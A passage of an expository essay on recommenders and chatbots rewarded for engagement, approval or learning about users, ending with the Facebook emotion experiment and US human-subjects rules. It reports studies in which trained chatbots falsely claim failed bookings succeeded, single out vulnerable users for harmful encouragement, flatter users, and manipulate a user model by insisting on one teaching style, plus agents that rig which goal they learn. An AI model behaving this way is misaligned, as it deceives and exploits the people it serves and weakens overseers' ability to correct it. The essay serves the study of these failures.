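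The penalised system's high total is weak evidence on its own, because its training maximised that same total. A better test is whether the method works when the operator has to rely on a learned model of its users. A penalised recommender trained on such a model scored 15.52 with the simulated users themselves, almost as much as one trained on them directly. The learned model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's total, putting it at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, but it still ranked the two recommenders correctly.

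Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-term recommender would manipulate people, and assumed they roughly knew how preferences lead to choices. The penalty can also discourage good changes, such as a recommendation leading a user to love jazz. The forecasts are more likely to be reliable if the records come from many different recommenders. An operator might therefore have to experiment on its users to find out which recommenders would distort their tastes.

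### Learning a goal while acting on it

A system that learns its goal from people may also be able to influence which goal it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as its goal. Banker brings an easy reward of 10, and doctor brings 1. If the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can pick the easier goal by asking the mother.

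Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's actions can change, on average, which goal it ends up with. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on facts outside the agent's control, so asking about the goal only reveals it. For example, if a child learns its goal by asking a parent, and both parents always agree, the choice of parent doesn't affect the answer.

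Preventing rigging isn't always enough. Suppose a coin flip decides which colour an agent plays at chess, and its goal is for that colour to win. Before the flip, the agent can arrange to have the goals swapped, so that it gets its reward for losing, which is much easier. The process still isn't riggable by the definition, because each colour is equally likely to be the one the agent wants to win.

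The researchers ran the career example on a small grid, where each step subtracts 0.1 from the agent's score. When the mother was going to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walked to the mother and back before collecting the money, scoring 9.5 instead of the 9.9 it would have scored by going straight to the money. The agent's training had already shown what the mother would say, so asking her produced no new information, but the banker goal only counted fully once she had answered.

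When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent asked neither. Without an answer, its reward was the average of the two goals, so it pursued the money and scored 4.9 on that average. It scored −0.1 on the goal its parents would have given it, when it could have scored 0.9. An auditor who treated questions as a sign of learning would misjudge the agent that asked its mother.

Armstrong and colleagues propose that the agent pursue the goal it would have learned under a fixed default behaviour. They compare this to telling an agent to follow the instructions that would have been in an envelope if nobody had switched it on, so that it gains nothing by writing its own. On the grid, this removed both problems. But designers would have to define the default and terms such as "asking" in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it is running will almost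 certainly be riggable, so the solution may conflict with the ability to correct a system later.

### Chatbots trained on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found similar problems in language models. They repeatedly trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and got an error the user couldn't see. Admitting the error usually brought a bad rating, and the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded.

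In another setting, users asked for help with problems such as drug use. Only 2% would approve of harmful encouragement, but the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and give them that encouragement, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples had little effect on the harmful advice, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out bad conversations stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking.

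The chatbot needed only one or two exchanges to learn these behaviours, and training it on conversations of up to ten steps added little. Williams and colleagues suspect that their training method was too unstable over longer conversations to show the full effect. The chatbot mostly exploited weaknesses that users already had. The closest parallel to the recommenders was a setting where users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to play down the dangers, because users who went ahead had a good experience at first and gave better ratings later in the conversation.

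Real users may be harder to fool than simulated ones. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a study that trained language models to win over simulated audiences, notes that real people can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabricated information.

### Evidence from Meta's products

Meta has trained chatbots on the reactions of real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies from the Meta AI assistant would get a heart emoji, and used its predictions as part of the chatbots' reward. About one in a thousand replies got a heart. In a live A/B test, the version trained with the most weight on hearts got 28% more of them, but its helpfulness and safety scores had dropped in earlier testing. Too much training also produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often use the heart to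 end a conversation, which made saying goodbye an easy way to get one. This shows a real product exploiting a habit of its users, though not changing their tastes.

Meta's character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger are a closer match for Krueger and colleagues' outer loop. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions. The final stage of training rewarded single replies, but staff also compared each new version with the old one in a seven-day A/B test. Seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch raised engagement, in one case by 19.4% among people who used the chatbots. If a style of reply made people more dependent on the chatbot over the week, it would do well in the A/B test even if the reward for single replies did not favor it.

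An A/B test of this kind is the opposite of context swapping, because each user stays with one version and that version is credited with any change it causes in them. Moving users between versions every day would prevent this, but it would also hide benefits that take a week to appear.

Selection was far weaker at Meta than in the simulations, where populations of up to 1,000 learners underwent selection every few rounds. Meta released eight versions in about nine months, and staff also monitored refusals, preachiness and overuse of emoji. Selecting for engagement didn't always increase it, either. The twelfth version beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons by a model trained to predict which replies people would find engaging, but use among active users then fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues report engagement, which can rise because a chatbot has improved or because its users have changed.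 To distinguish these causes, Meta would have to measure what people wanted before and after, as Carroll and colleagues propose.

All these systems were trained or selected for clicks, accuracy or approval, not for how much they learned. A reward for information might instead favour unpredictable users, because there is always more to learn about people whose tastes keep changing. None of the simulations tested whether a recommender would make its users less predictable in order to learn more.

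## Chatbots trained to learn about the person they advise

A chatbot can explore within a single conversation by asking a question or making a suggestion partly to learn about the user from the reply. The simulated recommenders and chatbots in the previous section were not rewarded for doing this. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots with an extra reward for working out what kind of person they were talking to. Their study is the most direct test so far of an adviser rewarded for learning about its users.

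The team, from Google DeepMind and two American universities, wanted chatbots to adapt to new users. Ordinary training scores a conversation only when it ends, which gives little indication of which early questions helped. A chatbot trained this way also tends to learn whatever suits the most common kind of user.

The method uses four language models. One is the chatbot in training, another plays the user, and a third scores the finished conversation. The fourth, called the user model, reads the conversation after each exchange and estimates how likely the user is to belong to each of several types. The chatbot's extra reward depends on those estimates.

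### Exercise clients and students

In the first task, the chatbot acted as a health adviser. It questioned a simulated client over several exchanges and then chose a fitness strategy. Each client's profile determined the right strategy, and the chatbot got its final reward only if it chose that one. It succeeded 54% of the time before this training, 68.5% after ordinary training, and up to 87.5% with the extra reward.

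Ordinary training worked less well on clients the chatbot hadn't met. Wan and colleagues suspect that the chatbot had memorised links between superficial details and strategies, whereas the extra reward taught it to ask questions that distinguish one client from another. This kind of exploration is hard to object to because the client who spends time answering the questions also gets the better plan, unlike the Yahoo readers who saw random stories so that Yahoo could choose better ones for others.

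In the second task, a chatbot taught a topic to simulated students, some of whom preferred stories and others hands-on activities. The final reward didn't depend on the student's preference. Google's Gemini model then compared pairs of lessons, one from a chatbot trained with an extra reward and one from a chatbot with ordinary training. The table gives results from the April 2025 version of the paper. A result of 50% would mean no difference.

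| What the extra reward measures | Wins on personalisation | Wins on conversation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the probability given to the student's true type | 75.25% | 40.25% |
| Increase in the logarithm of that probability | 74% | 57.5% |

The two rewards use the same estimates and produced almost the same personalisation, but one made the lessons worse and the other made them better. A developer who looked only at personalisation would have picked the reward in the first row. Wan and colleagues write in the abstract of the final version that the method works "while maintaining conversation quality", and they add on their project page that this requires a proper choice of reward.

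### Paying for knowledge once or every turn

Some rewards depended on how accurate the user model was at each turn, and others on how much its accuracy had just improved. Suppose there are two types of user, equally likely at the start. The probability the user model assigns to the true type rises from 0.5 to 0.7, then to 0.9, and stays there.

| Turn | Belief in the true type | Reward for the level above chance | Reward for the increase |
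|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.4 | 0.4 |

The chatbot learns nothing about the user after the second turn, yet more than half of the first total comes from the last two turns. Ten more turns of small talk would add another 4 points. Wan and colleagues found that rewarding the level of knowledge did lengthen conversations. The chatbot was being rewarded for facts it already had, though an outsider might have taken the longer conversations as a sign of greater curiosity.

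If the designers reward the increase in belief instead, extra turns add no reward once the learning stops. The chatbot also can't gain reward by confusing the user model and then clearing up the confusion, because a fall in belief from 0.9 to 0.5 subtracts 0.4 from its reward and the recovery only adds that back. It could gain reward this way if the designers rewarded rises but didn't penalize falls.

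### Does the bonus change the best behaviour?

Rewarding increases also has a theoretical justification. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses a designer can add without changing which behaviour is best. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its *potential*, and adds a bonus each time the system moves from state *s* to state *s′*:

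F(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is the weight on the next step relative to the present one. Whatever potentials the designer picks, the bonus doesn't change which behaviour is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of bonus may change it, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Researchers call the method *potential-based reward shaping*. In the two-type example, the potential is the belief in the user's true type, and with γ at 1 the bonus is the increase in that belief.

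Wan and colleagues cite the theorem in support of such rewards, which they expect to make good behaviour easier to learn without changing what counts as good. But conversations end, and Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the guarantee then needs an extra condition. Over *N* steps, all the potentials in between cancel out, which leaves:

total with bonus = original total + γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

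The system's behaviour can affect the potential it ends with, though not the potential it starts with. In Grześ's example, an agent can finish in a state with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, or in one with no reward and a potential of 1,000. The bonus makes the second state score higher whenever γ is above about 0.1.

Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero at the end of every episode, so that the last step cancels the shaping reward the agent has accumulated. For example, answering a user's question immediately might be worth 0.8, while asking several personal questions first might annoy the user and lower the value to 0.6, but raise the chatbot's belief in the user's true type from 0.5 to 0.9.

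| Chatbot's behaviour | Task reward alone | With a reward for increases | With the final potential also set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Asks personal questions first | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Rewarding increases in knowledge stops the chatbot from padding the conversation, but the chatbot still gets a one-time reward for learning about the person. Here that reward of 0.4 is enough to make it question someone who only wanted an answer. Setting the final potential to zero makes the bonuses add up to −0.5 in every conversation, so answering at once is best again. Designers would also have to set the final potential to zero when training cuts a conversation off after a fixed number of turns. Grześ cites an earlier proof that the guarantee holds without this step as the number of steps in the conversation approaches infinity, but that doesn't help with a lesson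 of a few exchanges.

In the teaching task, however, setting the final potential to zero would have removed much of the bonus's value, because the final reward did not depend on the student's preferred style. A bonus that left the best behaviour unchanged would have given the chatbot no lasting reason to learn that style. The gain in personalisation suggests that the bonus changed the chatbot's goal, unless training stopped before the chatbot had found its best behaviour. A designer may want to change the goal, but then the theorem does not rule out harm to other things the designer cares about, such as the quality of the conversation.

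The exercise task didn't have this problem, because the right strategy depended on the client, which gave the chatbot an incentive to ask questions even without the bonus. Designers who can measure whether the final advice suits the person could reward that, and add a bonus only to speed up training, with its final potential set to zero.

### Making users easier to classify

A more serious failure came from a reward based on entropy, the measure of uncertainty used to define information gain. The chatbot received this reward for making the user model more certain, whether or not the model was right.

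Against the chatbot with ordinary training, the resulting teacher won 96% of comparisons on personalisation for students with one learning style and 0.5% for students with the other. In one example, a student asked for stories, but the teacher insisted on hands-on activities. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior" and explain it as an attempt to convince the user model that the student was one particular type, instead of adapting to the student's actual type. If the two styles were equally common, the teacher's overall win rate would be about 48%, which would look like a harmless lack of improvement.

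A made-up comparison shows why the entropy reward allows this. One teacher asks students what they prefer, and the user model assigns 90% probability to the correct answer. Another teacher gives everyone hands-on lessons and gets them to go along, until the user model assigns 99% probability to every student preferring hands-on lessons, although half of them prefer stories.

| Reward | Teacher who asks | Teacher who insists, hands-on student | Teacher who insists, story student | Teacher who insists, average |
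|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in probability of the true type | 0.40 | 0.49 | −0.49 | 0 |
| Increase in its logarithm (bits) | 0.85 | 0.99 | −5.64 | −2.33 |
| Reduction in entropy (bits) | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Only the entropy reward favours the teacher who insists. The logarithmic reward penalises this teacher most heavily, because it imposes a large penalty for confidence in the wrong answer.

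When the user model's probabilities are right, though, the logarithmic and entropy rewards agree on average. If the user model gives its prediction a 90% probability and is correct nine times in ten, the logarithmic reward is 0.85 bits nine times in ten and −2.32 bits the tenth time. The average is 0.53 bits, the same as the reduction in entropy. The two rewards differ on average only when the chatbot can make the user model confident without making it accurate. The bank in the earlier example improved its score by making its customers' behaviour more predictable, whereas the teacher only needed to make its students look predictable to another model.

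Rewards that check the user model against the student's true type avoid this, but researchers know the true type only because they assigned it. A company would have to ask real users for their preferences or infer them from later behaviour, and a chatbot that had talked a student into accepting hands-on lessons might influence both the answers and the behaviour. The method also assumes that a person's type stays fixed throughout the conversation. If a teacher could really change what a student prefers, rewarding accuracy would encourage it to change the student to a type that is easy to recognise. The child in Armstrong and colleagues' example had the same opportunity when it chose which parent to ask about its career.

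One entropy reward worked well in the exercise task, raising the success rate to about 84%, nearly as high as the best reward that used the true type. This is probably because the chatbot got its final reward only for the strategy that matched the client's profile, so it would have gained little by misleading the user model. In the teaching task, the final reward didn't require the chatbot to follow the student's real preference. Even the chatbot with ordinary training exploited this by adopting a style called "role-playing video", which no student had asked for but which got high scores.

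Simulated students may also be easier to influence than real ones. A language model playing a student can drift from its initial preference and agree with whatever the teacher suggests, while a bored child might complain or leave. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained simulated users to stay in character and reduced their inconsistencies by more than 55%. Repeating the teaching study with more consistent students would show how much of the controlling behaviour depended on students who gave in too easily.

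### Choosing questions by information gain

A chatbot can also seek information without any special training. Before each question, it lists several candidates, estimates how much the answer to each would reduce its uncertainty, and asks the best one.

Suppose a chatbot has four exercise plans to choose from, all equally likely to be right for the client. A yes-or-no question that splits them two and two yields one bit of information, while one that separates a single plan from the other three yields 0.81 bits. If the first question is confusing and the client gives the wrong answer one time in ten, it yields only 0.53 bits, so the second question is better.

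Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) developed a method of this kind in *BED-LLM*, named after Bayesian experimental design, the statistical theory of choosing informative experiments. It uses a language model's predictions to estimate the information gain of each question, given the answers so far. In games of twenty questions and tests of inferring a user's preferences, the method did substantially better than telling the model to ask good questions.

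The result depends on what the system is designed to learn. Asking whether the client prefers tea or coffee could yield a full bit of information about the client but none about which plan is best. Even a question about the plan is useless if the remaining plans are almost equally good, just as testing the option worth either 0 or 40 was useless earlier. Information gain also ignores how private a question is. A question about pregnancy or debt may divide the possibilities evenly, and a system that counts only bits will ask it as readily as an equally informative question about running shoes.

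Selecting questions this way is easier to inspect than a trained tendency to ask them. The developer can record each candidate question, its estimated information gain, and the uncertainty it was meant to reduce. The user also sees the question and can decline to answer, whereas a viewer can't tell which videos a recommender chose as tests. But if the chatbot explores through its advice instead, for example by recommending a plan to find out how the user reacts, the user doesn't see that the advice is a test.

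### Advice that stops people gathering evidence

Advice can also lead people to collect less information themselves. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a person who gets advice from an AI system, decides how much further evidence to pay for, and then acts. In the model, accurate advice can lead to worse decisions even though the person reasons perfectly and understands how reliable the advice is.

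In the main example, a doctor decides whether to treat each patient. Treatment has a payoff of 3 for the 10% of patients who are severely ill, 1 for the 30% who are mildly ill, and -3 for the other 60%, for whom it is unsafe. The doctor can order tests, and tests that remove more uncertainty cost more. The AI system identifies severe cases without error but can't tell the other two groups apart.

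| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients treated | 23% | 10% |
| Average benefit to patients | 0.364 | 0.300 |
| Average cost of tests | 0.244 | 0 |
| Benefit minus cost | 0.120 | 0.300 |

Without the AI system, the doctor orders tests, mainly because missing a severe case or treating the wrong patient would be very harmful. Those tests also find some of the mildly ill patients. With the AI system, the doctor treats the severe cases and stops testing everyone else. One third of the remaining patients would benefit from treatment, but a test that identified them perfectly would add only about 0.33 on average and cost 0.64. Less thorough tests aren't worthwhile either. The doctor saves money and effort, but the average benefit to patients falls by 17.6%.

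Chen and colleagues proved that this can't happen when there are only two possible conditions. Advice can then make one condition seem more or less likely, but it can't settle one question and so remove the reason to investigate another. They also found that, with more than two conditions, advice never lowers the average quality of decisions if the task is to identify the patient's condition, every correct answer is equally valuable, and evidence has the same kind of cost as in the example.

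Improving the advice a little may not help. Whenever advice is harmful in this way, there is a series of increasingly informative versions that first make decisions worse and then make them better. The early versions discourage people from testing but aren't informative enough to replace the tests. Making advice easier to interpret can also make decisions worse, because people who would have ignored it and investigated for themselves now rely on it.

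These mathematical results about ideal reasoners show that the harm is possible, but not how common it is. Chen and colleagues recommend that anyone auditing an AI adviser record both what people finally decide and whether they order fewer tests, read fewer records or do fewer checks after getting its advice.

If the doctor stops testing patients whom the AI system doesn't flag, the system gets no data that would help it distinguish mild cases from unsafe ones. Similarly, Waze has no morning speeds for a road when it keeps sending drivers elsewhere. An adviser rewarded for information would therefore have a reason to leave the doctor uncertain. In the example, withholding the alerts would raise the average benefit to patients by 0.064, but the doctor would pay 0.244 for the tests that produced this gain. Paying for the most useful tests would be more honest and would let the doctor use the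 alerts.

### What developers disclose

Companies have disclosed more about training chatbots on users' reactions than about training them to learn about users. Engineers at Cursor and Meta have described the steady stream of responses they get from programmers who use Cursor and people who use Meta's chatbots. OpenAI's ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. This exploration is open, because the user can see that the company wants to learn something and can ignore the question. OpenAI also lets people who use ChatGPT outside a business account turn off training on their conversations, but that setting controls what the company does with the data afterwards, not whether the user takes part in a test.

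On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the chatbot flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (May 2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

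The new version scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway. The company later promised to give such warnings more weight, even when A/B test results are good, and to let volunteers try some new versions before release.

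This failure came from rewarding approval, and OpenAI's account doesn't mention a reward for information. But the company said that ChatGPT's memory of a user could make flattery worse in some cases, although it had no evidence that memory generally does so. A chatbot that knows a person well can use that knowledge to give better advice or to say what the person wants to hear. The simulated chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on approval did the latter when it identified the few users who would welcome harmful encouragement.

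The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, require models to be honest with users and forbid them to steer users in pursuit of an agenda, directly or indirectly. A chatbot rewarded for learning about users could ask them what they want without breaking either rule. Steering them towards the choices most informative to the company would be hard to reconcile with the ban on pursuing an agenda, and hiding the reason would conflict with the rule on honesty. However, the Model Spec describes intended behaviour and doesn't list the rewards that OpenAI uses in training.

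No developer is publicly known to reward a deployed assistant for information gain. Google DeepMind took part in the teaching study, so a leading company has researched the idea, but Wan and colleagues report results only from simulated users. Frequent questions from a commercial chatbot would not be good evidence of such a reward, since Cursor's Composer began asking more questions simply to avoid risky edits. A company could also produce a more inquisitive chatbot by accident. If people return more often to a version that asks about their lives and remembers the answers, an A/B test for engagement will favour it, and the staff may never consider how much it has learned about them.

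## The Facebook emotion experiment and the rules for research on people

The students in the chatbot study were simulated, but in January 2012 Facebook ran an experiment on hundreds of thousands of real users without telling them. Many people objected when the results came out in June 2014.

Facebook's News Feed shows each user only some of their friends' posts, because friends usually write more than one person can read. A ranking algorithm picks the posts, and Facebook keeps testing changes to it. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) present their experiment as one of these tests. Kramer worked at Facebook, Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Guillory was Hancock's graduate student at the time.

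Facebook's chief technology officer later explained in *Research at Facebook* (Schroepfer, 2014) that the company ran the experiment because studies in 2011 had suggested that friends' positive posts made people feel bad. The company wanted to know whether this was true and whether it should change anything.

### What Facebook hid and what it measured

For one week, software hid some posts from 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. One group saw fewer posts with positive words and another saw fewer with negative words. The software counted a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list, so the researchers didn't read any posts. Each time a user opened the feed, each post of the relevant kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user's ID number. Hidden posts stayed on friends' own pages and could appear in the feed at another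 time.

Positive words appeared in 46.8% of posts and negative words in 22.4%, so hiding positive posts removed more of the feed than hiding negative ones. Each experimental group therefore had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts regardless of content. In the positive experiment, both the experimental group and its control group lost up to about 42% of their feeds.

The researchers then measured what percentage of the words in people's own posts were emotional. The table shows the difference from the control group, in percentage points.

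| Posts that Facebook hid | Positive words | Negative words | Total words written, relative to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 | +0.04 | 96.7% |
| Negative | +0.06 | −0.07 | 99.7% |

The largest change is one fewer positive word per thousand words written. The roughly 620,000 people who posted that week wrote about 200 words each, so this is one fewer positive word for every five people over the whole week. The effect is 0.02 standard deviations. Kramer and colleagues give the smallest of the four effects as 0.001, which has often been quoted since, but this is probably a misprint because their test statistic implies about 0.01. They argue that even an effect of 0.001 matters at Facebook's size, because it would have changed hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013.

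Word counts are a rough measure of mood, because someone who sees fewer cheerful posts may write less cheerfully to fit in, without feeling sadder. Kramer and colleagues reply that mimicry alone can't explain why people who saw fewer negative posts wrote more positive words as well as fewer negative ones, but a wish to match the general tone of the feed could explain both. The results are evidence against the worry that friends' good news makes people miserable, at least as far as their posts reveal it. Facebook also learned that people post less when it hides positive posts, which is useful to a company that depends on its users' posts.

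### Consent by terms of service

*Emotional Contagion*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, summarises critics' two main complaints. They said that users had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms and that no outside body had given the study a meaningful ethical review.

The paper said that all users accept Facebook's Data Use Policy when they open an account, and that this amounted to informed consent. But the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, says on its case page *In re* that the policy in force during the experiment, in January 2012, didn't mention research, testing or analysis. Facebook added those uses four months later, in May 2012.

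Adding the word "research" wouldn't have settled the matter. Kuhs (2016), in *Need for Informed Consent in the Age of Ubiquitous Human Testing*, argues that such policies should never count as consent to research meant to change behaviour, because people have to accept them to use the site and typically don't read them. In a letter to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the University of Maryland law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry (2014) pointed out that both versions of the policy described what Facebook did with data it had observed, but neither said that the company would change what people saw in order to produce new data. Any adviser's privacy policy would have the same gap if it covered the records of people's choices but not the tests that produced them.

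EPIC had already complained on July 3, 2014 to the FTC, which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices. It accused Facebook of deceiving users by testing them without notice and by sharing their data with university researchers, though Cornell denied that its professor had ever had access to the data. EPIC also accused Facebook of breaking a privacy settlement with the FTC, but that charge was weaker because the settlement took effect about six months after the experiment. The British and Irish data protection authorities also said they would look into the experiment.

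*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published the paper, attached a warning to it but didn't retract it. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014), the editor-in-chief wrote that it was a matter of concern that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of informed consent and the right to opt out. He added that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule when it collected the data, and that the rule didn't bar the researchers from using the data.

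### The Common Rule, step by step

The *Common Rule* is the US federal regulation on research with human subjects. It is called common because many federal agencies, fifteen at the time of the dispute, adopted the same text. It puts into law the principles for research on people that a national commission set out in the *Belmont Report* of 1979. To decide whether the rule restricts a particular experiment, a reviewer has to answer several questions in order.

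The first is whether the activity is *research*, meaning a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge. An experiment on whether emotions spread between people fits this definition. A test of which button colour gets more clicks on one website usually doesn't, because its purpose is to improve that website.

The research must also involve a *human subject*, meaning a living person whom the researcher gets information about by intervening or interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher handles. Changing someone's surroundings for research purposes counts as intervening. Facebook's users were therefore human subjects, even though only software read their posts. Drivers or viewers would also be human subjects in a research study that altered the advice they received.

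Even then, the rule covers only research that the federal agencies conduct or fund. Institutions that receive this funding sign an assurance promising to follow the rule, either for their federally funded research or for all their research. Cornell had promised to follow it for all its research. Facebook received no federal research money and had signed no assurance.

An institution bound by the rule must normally send the study to its institutional review board (IRB). The study may qualify for a quicker review if it involves no more than *minimal risk*, meaning that the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine medical or psychological examinations.

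Researchers must also get *informed consent*. They have to explain the study's purpose and procedures, describe the foreseeable risks, name someone who can answer questions, and make clear that taking part is voluntary. An IRB can waive consent if the study meets all of these conditions:

1. It involves no more than minimal risk.
2. The researchers couldn't practicably carry it out without the waiver.
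3. If it uses private information that identifies people, the researchers couldn't practicably do the study with anonymous information instead. (A revision of the rule added this condition after the Facebook dispute.)
4. The waiver won't harm the participants' rights or welfare.
5. Where appropriate, the researchers tell participants about the study afterwards, which is known as *debriefing*.

An IRB might well have approved Facebook's experiment on these terms, as the bioethicist Michelle Meyer argued in an article of June 29, 2014. The article is in Grimmelmann's collection of documents on the affair, *The Facebook Emotional Manipulation Study* (The Laboratorium, 2014). The changes to the feed lasted a week, and telling users about them would have spoiled the results. But Facebook never debriefed anyone, and it acknowledged that the study may have included minors, for whom the federal rules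 generally require a parent's permission. A board would probably have asked the researchers to fix both problems.

The definition of minimal risk works oddly for online advisers because it compares an experiment's risks to those of daily life, and daily life on Facebook already included frequent, unannounced changes to the feed. A company that experiments often therefore makes its next experiment look more ordinary. A review board could avoid this by comparing the altered feed to the best feed the company could have shown, but the rule doesn't require that comparison.

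### Product tests and university partners

A typical product test falls outside the Common Rule for two separate reasons. The company isn't bound by an assurance of compliance, and a test meant only to improve its own product isn't research as the rule defines it. A bandit that explores to improve its own recommendations falls outside the rule for the same reasons. When Google hid part of its video collection from some users and published what it learned, the test may have counted as research, but Google still wasn't bound by an assurance.

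The second reason leads to strange results. Suppose a company hides the same posts from the same users twice, once to write a scientific paper and once to increase advertising revenue. Only the first counts as research, even though the users' experience is identical. According to EPIC, Meyer and 32 other ethicists complained in the journal *Nature* that the public was letting companies study people for profit but punishing Facebook for sharing what it had found.

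When a company works with a university that has signed an assurance, the university can't ignore the rule just because the company collected the data. Cornell said its staff had barely been involved. According to the statement in VentureBeat's *Cornell University* (2014), Facebook had conducted the research independently and Hancock had seen only the results, not the data. The university's IRB therefore concluded that he was "not directly engaged in human research" and that it didn't need to review the study. A spokesman told The Cornell Daily Sun (2014) that Hancock and Guillory had taken part in early discussions and in analysing the results, but not in collecting users' data.

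The published paper describes a larger role for the Cornell researchers. It lists all three researchers as designers of the study, although only Kramer carried it out. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for the journal, defended its acceptance partly on the ground that the Cornell researchers were working with a "pre-existing dataset". She told Retraction Watch by email that the data had presumably existed by the time they applied to Cornell's board. But if they helped design the experiment, they were partly responsible for the form the dataset took.

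Meyer told VentureBeat that this was why she rejected Cornell's description of the work. But she thought the university was right that it didn't have to review the study. The federal office that oversees the rule had issued non-binding guidance on when a researcher's contribution "engages" an institution in research, and Cornell had adopted this guidance as its policy. She said the Cornell researchers' contributions did not engage the university under that policy.

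Grimmelmann and Henry called the board's reasoning badly mistaken. They pointed out that it would have let Facebook run Stanford University's notorious prison experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners, at its nearby headquarters without review. In *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (2015), Grimmelmann calls the danger *IRB laundering*, in which a regulated institution outsources enough of a study to an unregulated one to avoid both review and informed consent. He considers preventing this the most urgent priority.

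Hancock and Guillory needed Facebook because only the company could alter its feed, and nothing suggests that they went there to escape review. But the danger doesn't depend on their motive. If Cornell's reading of the rules is correct, a professor can help design an experiment on hundreds of thousands of people, let the company run it, and write up the results without any review board considering whether the experiment should take place.

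### Facebook's own review

Facebook announced new rules for its research in October 2014. Schroepfer admitted that the company should have considered studying the question without an experiment, consulted more senior people, and explained itself better when the paper came out. He didn't say that Facebook should have asked users for permission or told them afterwards.

Under the new rules, Facebook required extra review before starting work with academics or research on particular groups of people or deeply personal subjects such as emotions. A panel of senior researchers, engineers, lawyers and policy and privacy staff would review the work. Fortune's *Facebook changing research methods after controversial mood study* (2014) noted that Facebook gave no detail about how the panel would do this. Meyer welcomed the company's promise to keep publishing but wrote for the Petrie-Flom Center (2014),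 a health law centre at Harvard, that nobody could judge the new process without knowing who sat on the panel and what rules it followed, including when it would require informed consent.

Facebook answered some of this two years later. Jackman (2016), in *Research review at Facebook*, explains that every research proposal went to a "research lead", an expert in the subject with training in ethics. The lead could quickly approve ordinary product tests, such as changing the size of a button, and passed sensitive proposals to a group of five experts. Such research could start only when all five agreed that the benefits were clear and that the researchers had dealt with the possible harms. The group often consulted people outside Facebook.

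Grimmelmann and Henry had asked the FTC to require more than this. They wanted a review group that included representatives of Facebook's users and that management couldn't overrule or punish for its decisions. They also wanted informed consent, waivable only under the Common Rule's conditions. Jackman doesn't mention user representatives, consent or debriefing. Meyer, who disagreed with Grimmelmann and Henry on much else, also worried about review by insiders. A Common Rule IRB must have at least one member who isn't a scientist and one from outside the institution, though she notes that a single person often fills both roles.

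Facebook's process also sorted studies mainly by subject. Research on grief would go to the five experts, while a system that continually tests ordinary posts or videos on users might need only a research lead's approval. The lead would approve a rule for choosing future experiments without knowing which people it would pick or what it would show them.

### The federal advisory committee on AI research

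In 2022 the US government asked its advisory committee on research with human subjects, known as SACHRP, how the Common Rule applies to AI. The committee approved one set of answers in July and a revised one in October. Its opinions aren't binding, but they show where federal advisers thought the rule was becoming outdated.

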